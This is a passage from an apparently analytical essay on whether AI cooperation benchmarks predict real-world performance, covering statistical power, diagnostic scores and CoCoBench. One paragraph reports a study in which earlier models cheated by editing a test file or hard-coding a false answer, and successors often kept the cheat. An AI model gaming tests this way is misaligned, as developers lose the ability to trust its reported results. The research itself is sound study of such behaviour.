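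With 50 systems, an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.22 to 0.22 on the semipartial scale. This would rule out the ideal gain of 0.30 but not a more modest one of 0.15 to 0.20. Ruling out gains of that size would take several hundred systems, or several studies that used the same test and outcomes so that their results could be pooled.

### Scores that diagnose without predicting

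A developer could object that a cooperation test doesn't need to predict anything, because its purpose is to find out what is wrong with an agent. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that were poor at the task, while small payments helped models that withheld information. A general capability score would not have distinguished the two problems. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how several agents plan physical tasks together, scores four coordination abilities separately and describes these scores as more suitable than the success rate for tracing a failure to a particular weakness.

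Wu and colleagues sorted 5,094 failed runs by whether the model had noticed the problem before it failed. In tests of sharing information, emotional intelligence and taking the initiative, it had noticed in only 12% to 19% of failures. In the other five kinds of test, it had noticed in 61% to 88% but still failed to act properly. Such detail can be useful because a developer would presumably need different training to fix failures to notice than failures to act properly.

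The objection is a good reason to run cooperation tests, and even a negative result from a study of 50 systems would not refute it. But diagnosing a fault also implies that repairing it will improve work outside the test, and sometimes the repair fails even within the test. In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues had models take over work in which an earlier model had cheated, and showed each new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. When the predecessor had edited a test file, the cheat survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. When it had written code to produce one false answer, the cheat survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22.

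Separate scores can also look more informative than they are. *CoCoBench* reports that its four abilities barely correlate (between −0.10 and 0.16) and takes this as evidence that they are distinct. Noisy scores would also correlate weakly, and all 897 runs behind the figures came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing a diagnosis is much easier than testing a ranking, because it takes only one system. A firm could apply the repair to a random half of its agent's negotiations and compare the closing rates of the two halves. To detect a rise from 60% to 68%, it would need about 560 negotiations in each half, but it would not have to wait for another model to be released. The firm would learn whether to keep the repair. To choose between agents from different developers, it would still need evidence that the scores rank them correctly on real work.
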